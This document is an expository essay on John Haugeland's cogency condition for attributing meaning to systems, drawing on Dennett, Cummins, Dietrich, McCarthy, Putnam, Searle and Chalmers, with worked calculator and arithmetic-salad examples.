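# Cogency conditions for attributing meaning and understanding to a system

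## What it is to attribute meaning to a system

A cogency condition is a test for claims that a system means, represents, believes or understands something. The system may be a person, an animal, a chess program or an adding machine. To apply the test, one assigns meanings to all the system's inputs and outputs, then checks whether the outputs, read that way, consistently make reasonable sense given what came before. The American philosopher John Haugeland set out the idea in *The nature and plausibility of Cognitivism* (1978) and developed it in *Semantic engines* (1981). Claims of this kind are called intentional attributions, though "intentional" here has little to do with doing things on purpose.

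### Aboutness

Haugeland and the philosopher Daniel Dennett define intentionality as aboutness in their encyclopedia entry *Intentionality* (1987). A belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. Hopes, fears and perceptions also have aboutness, as do sentences, headlines, films, maps and computer programs. The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano thought that intentionality distinguished the mental from the physical, and he concluded that mental phenomena could not be a kind of physical phenomenon. Many later philosophers have rejected this conclusion but agreed that intentionality is peculiar.

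Aboutness differs from other relations in three ways. First, a cup can sit on a table only if the table exists, but people have believed in Poseidon, who did not exist. Second, if Jones is the Mad Strangler, then anyone who sits next to Jones sits next to the Mad Strangler, whatever they think. Yet someone can hope that Jones will marry her sister without hoping that the Mad Strangler will. Third, a cup stays the same cup when someone moves it to a shelf, but a belief about a frog cannot become a belief about a house and remain the same belief. So nobody can discover what a state is about just by tracing the wires that lead out of it, because sometimes the thing it is about does not exist, and sometimes it is something no wire could reach, such as the number seven.

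The ink marks "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" are about Napoleon because people with beliefs about Napoleon use them to communicate. Many philosophers hold that all sentences, pictures and machines derive their meaning from minds in this way, and that only minds have original intentionality, which is meaning that does not derive from anything else.

Saying what a state is about, whatever the source of that aboutness, adds to a physical description a standard that the system can fail to meet. Dennett and Haugeland's example is a soft-drink machine in the United States that accepts quarters. When a quarter drops in, the machine's mechanism goes into a certain state, Q. It also goes into Q when a metal slug with the right physical properties drops in. Physics covers both events equally well, and in neither has anything gone wrong. Only someone who takes Q to mean "here is a quarter" can call the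 second event a mistake. In this case Dennett and Haugeland trace the standard to the people who designed, own and use the machine.

The two ways of talking also have different uses. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagines playing against a chess computer and trying to predict its next move. A player could in principle trace the electrical energy of the last input through the circuits until the reply came out on paper, which Dennett calls taking the physical stance. The player could instead take the design stance, studying the program and working out what move it should produce if nothing breaks down. Dennett thought neither was feasible against the best machines of the day, even for their designers. The player could still ask which move would be most rational, given the goals and rules of chess and the information the machine has about the position. This is the intentional stance,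 and it involves ascribing beliefs and desires to the machine, or at least things that serve the same purpose in the prediction. Dennett was not concerned with whether the computer really has beliefs. He defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict, at least sometimes, by ascribing beliefs and desires to it.

### A calculator described twice

We can start with a pocket calculator, which is simpler than a chess computer, provided we pretend at first not to know what it is for.

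A calculator is a flat box with keys and a narrow window where small segments light up when someone presses the keys. An observer could accurately predict its behavior from a table that pairs each sequence of key presses with the resulting pattern of light. The table would contain no numbers, and the marks on the keys would serve only to tell one key from another.

A token is a mark, signal or move that a system takes in or puts out. Each distinguishable key press is one of the box's input tokens, and each distinguishable pattern of light is one of its output tokens. A difference counts only if it matters to how the box works, so a gentle press and a firm press of one key are the same token if the box responds to both alike.

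People would ordinarily say that the box adds. The philosopher Robert Cummins points out in *Interpretational Semantics*, a chapter on representation in computing systems, that this is stranger than it seems. Adding means going from a pair of numbers to their sum, and numbers, whatever they are, are not states of a box. The box's inputs and outputs are only key presses and lights.

Cummins closes the gap with a mapping. Let *g* be the function that the observer's table records. It takes a sequence of presses (clear, N, plus, M, equals) to a display D. Let *I* be an assignment of numbers to the tokens N, M and D. Then the box is an adder under *I* if, whenever *g* takes a sequence containing N and M to the display D,

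*I*(D) = *I*(N) + *I*(M).

In Cummins's vocabulary, the box *satisfies* g, because presses and displays literally happen to it. By satisfying g it *instantiates* addition, because g, read through *I*, is addition. He compares the arrangement to Tower Bridge in London, with the physical process as the lower span, addition as the upper span, and *I* as the towers. Suppose someone presses clear, 2, plus, 3, equals. The presses cause five segments to light up in the window. *I* maps the presses to the numbers two and three, which addition takes to five. *I* also maps the pattern of light to five, so the spans join. Cummins requires only that the right display would *normally* follow, so a failure caused by a flat battery does not rule out instantiation.

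The display needs interpreting even though it shows a "5" and people read "5" as five. Cummins imagines that somebody has crossed the display wires so that the shapes "5" and "8" change places throughout. Now 2 + 3 produces an "8" and 4 + 4 produces a "5", and a customer would think the box was faulty. But it still adds, and anyone who reads its "8" as five and its "5" as eight will get correct sums from it. The meaning a shape has for people outside now differs from the meaning it has in the working of the box, and we need both to make sense of the complaint that the display is scrambled. Cummins also imagines an archaeologist who digs up a device and knows from documents that it is an adding machine, but has no idea how to enter a number or read one off. Turning the handle is more or less random fiddling until the archaeologist finds a reading under which the device works out sums.

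Such a reading is what Haugeland calls an interpretation, a regular, systematic specification of what *all* the tokens of a system mean. The assignment of meanings must stay the same from one output to the next. A person who reads the crossed display correctly for one sum, and then changes the reading to suit the next, has not interpreted the box.

It also has to be tested against the outputs in their context. The pattern for five is right after 2 + 3 but wrong after 4 + 4. Even the last few presses may not be enough to tell whether an output is right. On many calculators, pressing plus, 1, equals straight after a result adds one to that result, so the same three presses can give 6 on one occasion and 42 on another. Someone who looked only at those three presses would think the calculator erratic. The context of an output is the whole run of earlier inputs and outputs, as interpreted, against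 which one judges it. The inputs and outputs have to be interpreted because key presses and lights, taken only as such, do not make any output the right one.

### Tokens with two lives

The observer's table and the arithmetic are two descriptions of one device. Logicians have a precise way of keeping such descriptions apart, which starts with the notion of a formal system. Haugeland explains a formal system as a kind of game, defined by its tokens, its starting position, and the moves its rules allow in any given position.

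Haugeland's example is a solitaire game with pegs. The board has thirty-three holes in the shape of a cross, with a peg in every hole except the middle one. On each move, the player jumps one peg over a neighbour into an empty hole and removes the peg jumped over. The player tries to finish with a single peg, in the centre. Nothing outside the game affects it, including the weather and the colour of the pegs. There are no borderline cases, since a peg is either in a hole or not. A player can find out whether the rules allow a move by checking a finite number of things. Haugeland calls a system with these features digital, and he takes all formal systems to be digital.

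Two games can therefore look nothing alike and be the same formal system. Haugeland describes a game with two baskets and thirty-three dominoes, each marked with a letter and a numeral. All the dominoes begin in the start basket except D4, which begins in the finish basket. A triad is three dominoes in sequence, such as D2, D3 and D4, and a move switches each member of a triad to the opposite basket. The rules allow this only when the middle domino and one of the others are in the start basket and the third is in the finish basket. This is the same formal system as the peg game, though hardly anyone would recognise it. If the dominoes are laid out in rows by letter and number, they form the cross, and switching D2, D3 and D4 is jumping the peg at D2 over the peg at D3 into the hole at D4. Whether something is a token of a formal system depends only on how the rules treat it.

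School algebra is a formal system in this sense. The tokens are equations, the starting position is a list of given equations, and a move adds a new equation to the list by some rule, such as cancelling a term that appears on both sides. A player could follow the rules without knowing that the letters stand for numbers. The tokens, positions and allowed moves make up the system's syntax, which leaves out all question of meaning. Semantics comes in with an interpretation, which connects the tokens to things outside the game, so that an equation can be true or false *of* something. Haugeland writes that "formal tokens can lead two lives", a syntactic one as counters in a self-contained game and a semantic one in which they are about the world. Equations have both lives, whereas the pegs have only the syntactic one. Algebra is useful because its rules preserve truth, so someone who begins with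 true equations and follows the rules will not arrive at a false one.

Haugeland defines a computer as an automatic formal system, a physical device that manipulates the tokens of a formal system by itself, according to the system's rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes how such a device links meaning to form, and form to physical causes. Around the turn of the twentieth century, mathematicians such as David Hilbert showed that rules sensitive only to the form of symbols can preserve much of what matters about their meaning. In 1936, Alan Turing argued that a machine can carry out any such rule-governed procedure. A device that works only by physical causes can therefore behave as if the meanings of its symbols were guiding it.

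One object can be several formal systems at once, which complicates interpretation. Haugeland observes that a computer's hardware may imitate a second machine with different rules, which imitates a third, and he denies that any of them is what the object *really* is. A calculator chip, for example, shuffles ones and zeros at one level of description and manipulates decimal numerals at another. An interpreter therefore has to specify which tokens are being interpreted before saying what they mean.

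### When such talk is earned

This became pressing in the 1970s, when cognitive science set out to explain behaviour by meaningful inner states. The behaviourists had tried to do without such states, and Haugeland thought they had failed because the subtler regularities of behaviour cannot even be described in behaviourist terms. But the behaviourists were right that one can always invent beliefs and desires to account for whatever an organism does, and an explanation that is so easy to invent does not explain much. In Dennett's terms, a theorist who calls some event in the brain a signal or a message "takes out a loan of intelligence", since a message needs something to understand it. The theorist has to repay the loan by showing how parts that understand nothing could do the work. The psychologist B. F. Skinner and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine refused to take out such loans, but cognitive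 science took them out freely, with the computer as its evidence that they could be repaid. In the doctrine that Haugeland called cognitivism, the states and processes that explain intelligent behaviour are "interpreted", meaning that the theorist regards them as meaningful or representational. Cognitivism therefore needed an account of when a theorist may regard them that way.

The writers introduced so far would not all give the same answer. For Dennett, the attribution is a pragmatic decision, worthwhile when it yields predictions we could not otherwise make. For Cummins, the calculator's states represent numbers because a suitable mapping exists, and there is no further fact to look for. Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, finds this straightforward but insufficient, because she wants to know what, if anything, assigning a content to a state contributes to explaining a mind.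 Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, is stricter still. He denies that computers process numerical information at all, arguing that symbols count as information only if they have some relevance for the thing that manipulates them.

Dretske's demand concerns what the symbols are to the system itself, and it is not obvious that any table of key presses and lights settles that. But an interpreter who meets an unfamiliar system usually has little more than such a table to go on. Haugeland's proposal starts from this limited evidence and has to answer which facts about a system's behaviour entitle anyone to an interpretation of it.

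## Haugeland's definition of a cogency condition

In the 1978 article, Haugeland asks what kind of explanation cognitive scientists give. They explain abilities, such as adding or holding a conversation. He argues that their work can be rigorous and empirical even though they are not mainly looking for equations between quantities, as mathematical physicists are. Anyone who says that a box adds has already interpreted it, and if the interpretation is wrong, they will try to explain an ability that the box does not have. A cogency condition is a check on the interpretation that a scientist can apply before trying to explain the ability.

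Three years later, in *Semantic Engines*, Haugeland made the condition part of his definition of interpretation. To interpret an automatic formal system is to find meanings for its outputs under which they "consistently make reasonable sense" when judged "in the light of the system's prior inputs and other outputs".

### What the wording rules out

Suppose a box prints "Thursday" whatever anyone types into it. An interpreter could take every input to mean "Which day comes after Wednesday?", and then the box would always be right. This reading is systematic because it never changes, but nobody would credit the box with knowing the days of the week, since its output does not depend on its input. That objection would not apply to a box that printed the right day for each of seven different questions.

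Dependence alone is easy to find, though. When someone lowers a stone into a tank, the water rises by an amount that depends on the stone. The philosopher Eric Dietrich notes in *Computationalism* (1990) that one could describe an object and the water it displaces as a system that computes Archimedes's principle. He thinks this would be wrong, because we use the principle to explain what the water does and do not see the water as computing anything. But he also doubts that any proposed way of excluding such cases works. The tank is awkward for Haugeland too, because one can read the stone's volume and the rise of the water as numbers, and under that reading the rise is always the correct answer.

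The interpretation has to cover the inputs as well as the outputs. Haugeland's sentence mentions only the meanings of outputs, but nobody can judge an output in light of the inputs unless the inputs have meanings too. Those meanings also have to stay fixed. Otherwise, if a calculator showed "9" after 2 + 3, an interpreter could excuse the error by deciding that the "3" meant seven this time.

The word "consistently" means that one lucky output is not enough. Haugeland counts only the inputs that came before an output, but he does not limit the "other" outputs in this way, so a later output can stop an earlier one from making sense. For example, a witness's claim that she spent the evening at home makes sense until she adds that she met a friend at the cinema that evening.

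The definition depends mostly on the phrase "reasonable sense", which Haugeland does not define. He knew of no satisfactory philosophical account of making sense and doubted that a precise definition was possible. In arithmetic, outputs make sense if they are consistently true. In most other activities, truth is only one of several considerations, and Haugeland admits that his list of the others is motley.

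Engineers call a device a black box when they describe it only by its inputs and outputs. In 1978, Haugeland used the term *intentional black box* (IBB) for a system whose input and output behaviour has an interpretation that meets a cogency condition, whatever is inside the system. A working calculator is one, and so is a clerk behind a hatch who takes in sums on slips of paper and passes back the answers. The term drew immediate comment in *The Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which published the article and printed short replies to it under the heading *Open Peer Commentary*. One reply is titled "Two remarks on the characterization of IBBs".

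### Boxes inside boxes

Calling something an intentional black box describes what it can do without explaining how it does it. Some intentional black boxes contain smaller ones that pass tokens to one another. Haugeland called such an arrangement an *information processing system*. Each part has an interpretation under which its own outputs make sense given its own inputs.

Dietrich, who credits Haugeland and Cummins with this style of explanation, gives the example of a device that multiplies by repeated addition. Given 4 × 7, it adds four sevens. We can imagine it with two parts, an adder and a counter, neither of which can multiply. The adder starts from zero and adds seven to its last result each round, producing 7, 14, 21 and 28. The counter starts at four, drops by one each round and stops the process at zero.

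Dietrich writes *F* for the function that the whole system computes, and *g*₁ to *g*ₙ for the functions that its successive steps compute:

*F* = *g*ₙ ∘ … ∘ *g*₁.

The small circles mean that each function works on the result of the one before. In the multiplier, each *g* is a round that adds 7 to the total and subtracts 1 from the number of rounds left. Starting from (4, 0), which means four rounds left and a total of zero, the rounds produce (3, 7), (2, 14), (1, 21) and (0, 28), giving the answer 28. An interpretation links the device's physical states to these numbers, and every state between the first and the last must serve as both the result of one step and the starting point of the next.

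The interpretations of a system's parts must be consistent with one another. In a calculator, a pattern that means fourteen when it leaves the adder must still mean fourteen when it comes back in. An interpreter who looks inside may therefore find that an interpretation that fit the keys and the display makes no sense of what passes between the parts.

Dietrich also requires that we understand the smaller functions beforehand. Explaining multiplying in terms of adding and counting doesn't help someone who doesn't know what those are. It also wouldn't help if one of the parts had to multiply, because the theorist would still be assuming the ability to be explained. Dennett called this kind of assumption a loan of intelligence, which the theorist repays by explaining the system through parts with simpler abilities than the whole. The adder may in turn consist of parts that add single digits,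 and so on down to parts that an engineer can explain as circuits, without interpreting them.

### The condition in symbols

Haugeland states the condition in words. The following version in symbols is a reconstruction. Let *i*ₜ be the system's input at step *t*, and *o*ₜ its output. The context of that output is the sequence of everything that came before it:

*c*ₜ = (*i*₁, *o*₁, …, *i*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁, *i*ₜ).

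Let *I* be an interpretation, fixed in advance, which gives each token a meaning. *I*(*c*ₜ) is then the context with every token in it replaced by its meaning. Finally, let *R* be the domain standard, which is what counts as reasonable in one kind of activity. Formally, *R* is a set of pairs, each consisting of a context and an output that would be reasonable in it. The system meets the cogency condition under *I* if

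(*I*(*c*ₜ), *I*(*o*ₜ)) ∈ *R* for nearly all *t*.

In the example of the calculator with the crossed display wires, each completed sum can count as one step. *R* pairs a request for the sum of two and three only with five. Reading the "8" in the window as eight therefore gives a pair outside *R*, while reading it as five gives a pair in *R*. If the user then presses plus, 1, equals, the interpreted context includes the earlier sum and its result, and *R* pairs that context with six.

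"Fixed in advance" means that the interpreter settles on *I* before seeing the outputs used to test it. The interpreter can use some outputs to find an interpretation, as Cummins's archaeologist did by fiddling with the handle, but must then test it on new sums.

Cummins's adder had only one correct display for each pair of numbers. The reconstruction is looser, because *R* can pair one context with many outputs. Haugeland points out that if someone asks a system for the capital of Illinois, "It is Springfield" and "I don't know" are both sensible replies, so a standard for conversation has to allow both.

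*R* also has to take in the whole context, because a reply that is sensible given some of the facts may not be sensible given more of them. The computer scientist John McCarthy discusses this kind of reasoning in his reply to Haugeland, *Comments on John Haugeland's "The Nature and Plausibility of Cognitivism"* (1978). People often jump to the conclusion that the things they have thought of are all the things there are. McCarthy calls a version of this circumscription induction, and he notes that a set of sentences can lead someone to a conclusion while a larger set that includes them leads to the opposite one. Suppose a woman lists two advantages of a job, assumes there are no others and turns it down. A friend then mentions a third, and she changes her mind. Both decisions made sense given what she knew at the time, so an interpreter who judged the refusal by what she learned later, or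 the acceptance by what she knew at first, would wrongly find her unreasonable.

### What the formula leaves open

The formula does not specify who supplies *R*, though this matters a great deal. If *R* contained every possible pair, every system would pass. For example, if any number counted as a correct answer to a sum, any device that displayed numbers would pass. How much one learns when a system passes therefore depends on how much *R* excludes.

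People have already written down the standard for some activities. Haugeland observes that the winning positions in chess have a precise definition, whereas a normal conversation or a good poem has none, and that anyone who wants to build a machine for conversation has to put major effort into characterising the desired result. In an earlier draft of his reply, with the same title, McCarthy (1977) remarked that Haugeland's criterion for a device that plays chess "can be stated more rigorously". That may well be true of chess, but for conversation an interpreter has little to rely on except a competent speaker's sense of what is reasonable, and competent speakers do not always agree.

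Haugeland also doesn't say how many failures the condition allows. "Nearly all" is a paraphrase of his word "consistently". He allows that an occasional lapse can be meaningful though false, but holds that constant random falsehood leaves the tokens without any sense. His definition doesn't settle the large range of cases between these two.

Anyone who applies the condition also has to say, or at least assume, which inputs count. Nobody can observe a system's response to every input, and Dietrich points out that a finite set of inputs and outputs fits infinitely many functions. Someone who has only seen a box handle sums below a hundred cannot tell from this whether it adds or computes a function that matches addition up to a hundred and then returns zero. Requiring success on all inputs would not solve the problem, because every real device has limited memory. An eight-digit calculator still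 adds, even though it cannot show a nine-digit sum.

McCarthy conjectures that a person can deal with symbols either by following learned rules for manipulating them or by translating them into an "internal language", and that only translation lets the person combine the information freely with other things they know. He thinks the main symptom of not understanding is a failure to draw conclusions that seem obvious to those who do understand. For example, a student who has memorised the procedure for one type of physics problem may give answers that make excellent sense on problems of that type, but a very strange reply when asked what would happen if the ball were heavier. If McCarthy is right, a narrow range of questions can hide a failure that a wider range would expose. Haugeland himself had doubts about whether even a wide enough range would establish understanding.

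### Truth, success, prediction and mechanism

Cogency is distinct from other merits of a system's behaviour, including truth, which is perhaps the easiest to confuse with it. If a system is asked for the capital of Illinois, Haugeland counts the false answer "It is Chicago" as much more sensible than "2 + 7 = 9", which is true but has nothing to do with the question.

Making sense in context is also different from succeeding. Suppose a route planner receives a report that a bridge is open and routes a driver over it, but the bridge has since closed. The journey fails, although the advice was reasonable in its context, which included the report. If the planner instead develops a fault and prints a random route that happens to avoid the closed bridge, the driver arrives on time even though the advice made no sense.

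Regular behaviour can also be perfectly predictable before anyone has interpreted it. *Two Black Boxes* (Dennett, 1992) describes two large boxes joined by a long copper wire. Pressing button *a* on the first box makes a red light flash on the second, and pressing button *b* makes a green light flash. Scientists run a few billion trials under all sorts of conditions and find no exceptions. They can predict the lights, but they have not yet assigned any meaning to the buttons or the lights, so the question of whether a red flash makes sense has not come up. Conversely, a friend's replies may make sense even though nobody could have predicted the words.

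Cogency is most easily confused with mechanism. Dietrich compares the device that multiplies by repeated addition with one that looks up the answer in a stored table of products. If the table covers every problem the first device can handle, the two devices give the same outputs for the same inputs. Both then meet the cogency condition for multiplication under the ordinary reading of their numerals, so both are intentional black boxes by Haugeland's definition.

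Dietrich denies that the second device is a multiplier, because it carries out no multiplication procedure and its builder needed a real multiplier, or something equivalent, to fill in the table. He argues that we have little reason to credit a system with computing a function until we have some idea how it does so. But he concedes that if the two devices took exactly the same time, gave off exactly the same heat and could not be opened, it would be both irresistible and reasonable to say that both multiply.

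That concession seems to me to give Haugeland most of what he needs.

An intentional black box is by definition judged from outside, but Dietrich's objection concerns what is inside it. The repeated adder and the table have the same ability, but the repeated adder is an information processing system whose parts add and count, while the table has no such parts.

A full account of the mechanism can also leave the interpretation unclear. McCarthy remarks that strings of beads can represent numbers, but someone who knows all about beads may still find Fermat's last theorem puzzling. A mechanism that works perfectly doesn't guarantee sensible outputs either. Haugeland notes that a chess program can follow its internal rules of thumb exactly and still blunder because the rules are clumsy.

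### Competence and performance

McCarthy's main contribution to the 1978 exchange was a distinction similar to this one. Haugeland's article had convinced him that he had long been a cognitivist, but he thought the name covered two positions. *Competence cognitivism* holds that the output of a mental process relates to its inputs as the conclusion of a deduction relates to its premises. *Performance cognitivism* adds that the process actually is one of deduction. McCarthy accepted the performance version for some mental phenomena and the competence version for many more.

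McCarthy uses this difference to answer critics who object that the brain gets some of its results too fast for deduction. He replies that this counts only against performance cognitivism. When someone catches a ball, for example, we can describe where she puts her hand as the right conclusion from the ball's speed and direction, without supposing that she, or anything in her, deduced it.

In Haugeland's terms, competence cognitivism is a claim about an intentional black box. It is a particularly strict claim because it makes deduction the domain standard. Haugeland's own standard is broader, since a question or a joke can make excellent sense in a conversation without following from anything. Performance cognitivism is closer to the claim that the box is an information processing system, although McCarthy complains that it needs more precision. He writes that even in machines it is unclear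 when a mechanism should count as cognitive, because some kinds of pattern matching are much closer to deductive reasoning than others.

The ball-catcher's behaviour could meet a cogency condition even if her brain contained no smaller boxes with interpretations of their own. Critics who reject cognitivism as an account of people's inner workings can still use Haugeland's condition to decide whether people's behaviour has a meaningful description.

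McCarthy found another of Haugeland's challenges harder to answer: how moods affect reasoning. He imagined that a melancholy mood is just a high concentration of a chemical, "melancholine", in the blood. How could a chemical change which long-term goals seem worth pursuing? It might make some sentences come into consciousness more often or more urgently than others. Or it might produce the sentence "I am melancholy", which could then affect what the person retrieves from memory, through a rule such as listing the things that might go wrong. McCarthy thought this second idea might work but found it "subjectively implausible".

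These proposals affect a cogency condition differently. If the mood produces a sentence, an interpreter can include that sentence in the context and ask whether a gloomy decision is reasonable for a melancholy person. If the chemical merely changes what comes to mind, it is not a token and has no meaning to include. Two people with the same interpreted context could then reach opposite decisions about whether to apply for a job. The interpreter would have to adopt a standard loose enough to accept both decisions, or count one of them as a lapse.

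## Why an arbitrary interpretation is no interpretation

We need a reason to accept a cogency condition, not just a way to apply it. In *Semantic Engines*, Haugeland argues in four steps that someone who assigns meanings to a system's tokens without regard to whether the outputs then make sense has not interpreted the system.

1. The tokens of a system, taken by themselves, do not favour one interpretation over another.
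2. Someone who adopts one interpretation therefore needs something that makes it stand out from the rest.
3. An interpretation under which the outputs make sense does stand out, because nearly all the others turn the outputs into gibberish.
4. Interpreting a system means making sense of it, so someone whose assignment yields only gibberish has not attributed any meaning to the system.

The calculator with crossed display wires illustrates step 1, since nothing about the shape "8" stops it from meaning five. Without step 2, the claim that a calculator recites the kings of France would be as good as the claim that it adds.

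Steps 3 and 4 are easier to doubt. A manufacturer can also make an interpretation stand out by printing a manual that explains what the display means. And false sentences have meanings, since "Paris is in Spain" could not be false unless it meant something. It is therefore unclear why a long run of false outputs should mean nothing.

### Arithmetic salad

Haugeland imagines finding an automatic formal system that prints strings of ordinary digits and signs, such as =5=1÷ and 71÷92×. Read in the usual way, they are nonsense, which he calls "arithmetic salad". But the usual way is only one way of reading fifteen marks (ten digits and five signs). If we keep the fifteen usual meanings and merely deal them out differently, the number of possible tables is

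15! = 15 × 14 × … × 1 = 1,307,674,368,000.

Haugeland tries two of these 1.3 trillion tables. We can call them F and T.

| Token | Meaning in table F | Meaning in table T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | equals | equals |
| 2 | plus | divided by |
| 3 | minus | times |
| 4 | times | minus |
| 5 | divided by | plus |
| 6 | zero | zero |
| 7 | one | nine |
| 8 | two | eight |
| 9 | three | seven |
| 0 | four | six |
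| + | five | five |
| − | six | four |
| × | seven | three |
| ÷ | eight | two |
| = | nine | one |

The system's six outputs then read as follows.

| Output | Under table F | Under table T |
|---|---|---|
| =5=1÷ | 9 ÷ 9 = 8 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 71÷92× | 1 = 83 + 7 | 9 = 27 ÷ 3 |
| =÷3−1−8 | 98 − 6 = 62 | 12 × 4 = 48 |
| =61=040 | 90 = 94 × 4 | 10 = 16 − 6 |
| +1−5940 | 5 = 6 ÷ 3 × 4 | 5 = 4 + 7 − 6 |
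| 84−1×5= | 2 × 6 = 7 ÷ 9 | 8 − 4 = 3 + 1 |

Under table F, all six outputs look like equations but are false, while under table T they are all true. Haugeland thinks table F leaves us with the same jumble in a tidier form.

The example also helps with the doubt about false sentences. If we swap the meanings of "7" and "8" in table F, the outputs are just as false as before, so nothing the system does favours table F over this variant, or over billions of others. If we make the same swap in table T, three of the six equations become false. The system's behaviour therefore supports table T over its variants, whereas someone who insists on table F is back at step 1, with marks that could mean anything. Even if a manual endorsed table F, it would only show what the manufacturer hoped the marks would mean, and nobody could learn any arithmetic by reading the outputs that way.

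Harnad (1994), in *Computation Is Just Interpretable Symbol Manipulation*, calls a similar demand the "cryptographers constraint": it must be possible to decode the symbols so that they all make systematic sense together. He points out that inventing symbols and strict rules for shuffling them is easy, but doesn't guarantee that a sensible reading exists. The demand means little for very small systems. If a device has only two states, which we read as "Life is like a bagel" and "Life is not like a bagel", we can swap the readings and lose nothing. But someone who swapped "red" and "green" throughout English would soon run into trouble with sentences about blood and grass.

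### How 7401 continues

Suppose the system begins a seventh output with 7401. We could not predict the next token from the marks alone. Table F turns the fragment into "1 × 4 =", which does not help either, because equations under table F have come out false in no particular pattern. Under table T, the fragment reads "9 − 6 =". If the output is true, the next token must mean three, so we should expect ×.

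Haugeland takes predictions like this as evidence that table T connects the marks to numbers. The connection also works in the other direction, since someone who did not know what twelve times four was could use the system to find out.

The new output confirms table T and helps rule out other tables. An equation needs an equals sign, and "1" is the only token in all six outputs, so "1" must mean equals. That leaves 14! tables, or about 87 billion. The positions of the other tokens show that "2", "3", "4" and "5" must mean the four operations. If numbers can't begin with zero, exactly two tables make all six outputs true. One is table T. The other, table S, is the same except that "0" means five and "+" means six. Under table S, the fourth output reads 10 = 15 − 5 and the fifth reads 6 = 4 + 7 − 5.

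Haugeland gives only table T, and his six outputs are not enough to choose between it and table S. But under table S, 7401 reads "9 − 5 =", so the next token should be "−", which means four in that table. One more token is enough to rule out one of the two tables, although some pairs of interpretations agree on every output a system could produce.

An interpretation that someone makes up afterwards can't be tested this way. A codebook could say that =5=1÷ means "Paris is in France", 71÷92× means "snow is white", and so on, so that all six outputs are true. But the codebook has no entry for 7401, so its author has to wait for the rest of the output before choosing a meaning for it. Table T applies to outputs that nobody has seen. If the system picked its final tokens at random, a prediction of this kind would succeed about one time in fifteen, and ten in a row would succeed about once in 577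 billion attempts.

The same problem arises if an interpreter may change the table for each output. The interpreter uses table T if the system prints 7401× and table S if it prints 7401−. If it prints 7401=, the interpreter can decide that 7, 0 and = now mean five, three and two, which gives 5 − 3 = 2. The interpreter does all the arithmetic and can find a suitable table for almost any ending, so we learn nothing about the system from finding one.

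A table can change without this problem if the interpreter decides beforehand how it will change. The Enigma cipher machine changed its letter substitutions with every keystroke, but a receiver who knew the settings could read a new message as easily as an earlier one.

### Two black boxes

A clever enough scientist might have found the pattern in Haugeland's outputs without thinking about numbers. Dennett's fable *Two Black Boxes* describes a case where that seems hopeless. A wire connects two boxes. Pressing button *a* on the first box makes a red light flash on the second, and pressing button *b* makes a green one flash. The second box also has an amber light, which never seems to flash. The scientists in the fable can already predict the red and green flashes, but they want to know what travels down the wire.

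The scientists tap the wire and find that each press sends 10,000 ones and zeros, in a different pattern every time. The second box contains an ordinary computer, which carries out a few billion operations on each pattern and then turns on a light. The scientists can trace every step. They can also feed in patterns of their own, and nearly all of these turn on the amber light, even those that differ by only one digit from a pattern that gave red. But they cannot tell which light a new pattern will turn on without working through everything the computer would do with it.

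Then the builders, Al and Bo, arrive and explain. Each had stored facts about the world on a computer, along with a program for drawing conclusions from them. Button *a* makes Al's computer pick a statement its stored facts support and send it down the wire as an English sentence in a standard code. Button *b* makes it send a falsehood. Bo's computer compares the sentence with its own stored facts and turns on the red light for a truth, the green for a falsehood and the amber for anything that is not a proper English sentence.

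After that, anyone can produce a red pattern by writing down the code for "Houses are bigger than peanuts". The explanation also accounts for an anomaly that had bothered the scientists. About once in a billion trials, a button turned on the wrong light, as we would expect if two people had compiled their facts separately and occasionally disagreed.

Dennett's philosophers object that "red" does not quite mean "true", because Bo had stored some errors and because some truths are too long for 10,000 digits. A better description might be a fairly short English sentence that agrees with what Bo's computer has stored. Dennett accepts that some description of the red patterns in terms of ones and zeros must exist, since the computer responds only to those, but he argues that nobody could state it compactly or use it to compose new examples.

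Dennett designed the boxes to give this result, so we cannot infer from the fable how many real systems are like them. It does show that an interpretation can be useful even when we already have a complete physical account. The scientists could explain each flash separately, but they could not say what the red patterns had in common until they read them as sentences.

### The rock and the wall

Two well-known arguments threaten step 3 because they suggest that interpretations that make sense are not rare. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave one in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988), and *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) examines it in detail. Putnam claims that every ordinary physical object exposed to its surroundings implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine that is always in one of a limited number of states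 and has rules for moving between them.

Take a machine that alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Putnam argues that signals from outside keep the rock from ever being in exactly the same total physical condition twice. We can therefore group the conditions it passes through in the first minute as *s*₁, those in the second minute as *s*₂, and so on up to *s*₇. Now we define

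A = *s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇,

B = *s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆.

By these definitions, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the machine should. The method works for any other sequence.

Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, makes a similar claim in much less detail. He writes that the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs. This kind of view is called unlimited pancomputationalism. According to *Does Every Physical System Compute?*, virtually everyone who works on the philosophy of computation thinks it trivializes the claim that something computes.

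The arbitrary mapping that Putnam and Searle discussed for computation also works for meaning. Someone could write a sensible seven-sentence conversation and assign its sentences in order to *s*₁ through *s*₇. Everything the rock "said" between 12:00 and 12:07 would then make sense in light of what it had said before. If this assignment counts as an interpretation, every rock is an intentional black box.

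The forum post *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* applies the same logic to a list of whole numbers instead of a rock. If we pair the first step of any computation with 1, the second with 2, and so on, we could conclude that the list carries out the computation, although we have only numbered the steps. *Searle’s wall, computation and representation* compares the wall to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to things that are green before a certain time or blue after it. A green emerald stops being grue at that time, although it hasn't changed.

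### Inputs that never came

Chalmers objects that Putnam has matched the machine's states only to what the rock happened to do. To implement the machine, the rock must also be such that *if* it were in state A, however it got there, it would move to state B. Chalmers does not rely on the objection that Putnam's states are unnatural jumbles of unrelated conditions, because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support it.

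Putnam's rock fails this requirement in two ways. If a lorry had driven past at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a condition that belongs to neither A nor B. And if the machine has states it did not enter during those seven minutes, nothing in the rock corresponds to them. Putnam has reproduced the record of one run, which Chalmers calls a trace, and many different machines could produce the same trace.

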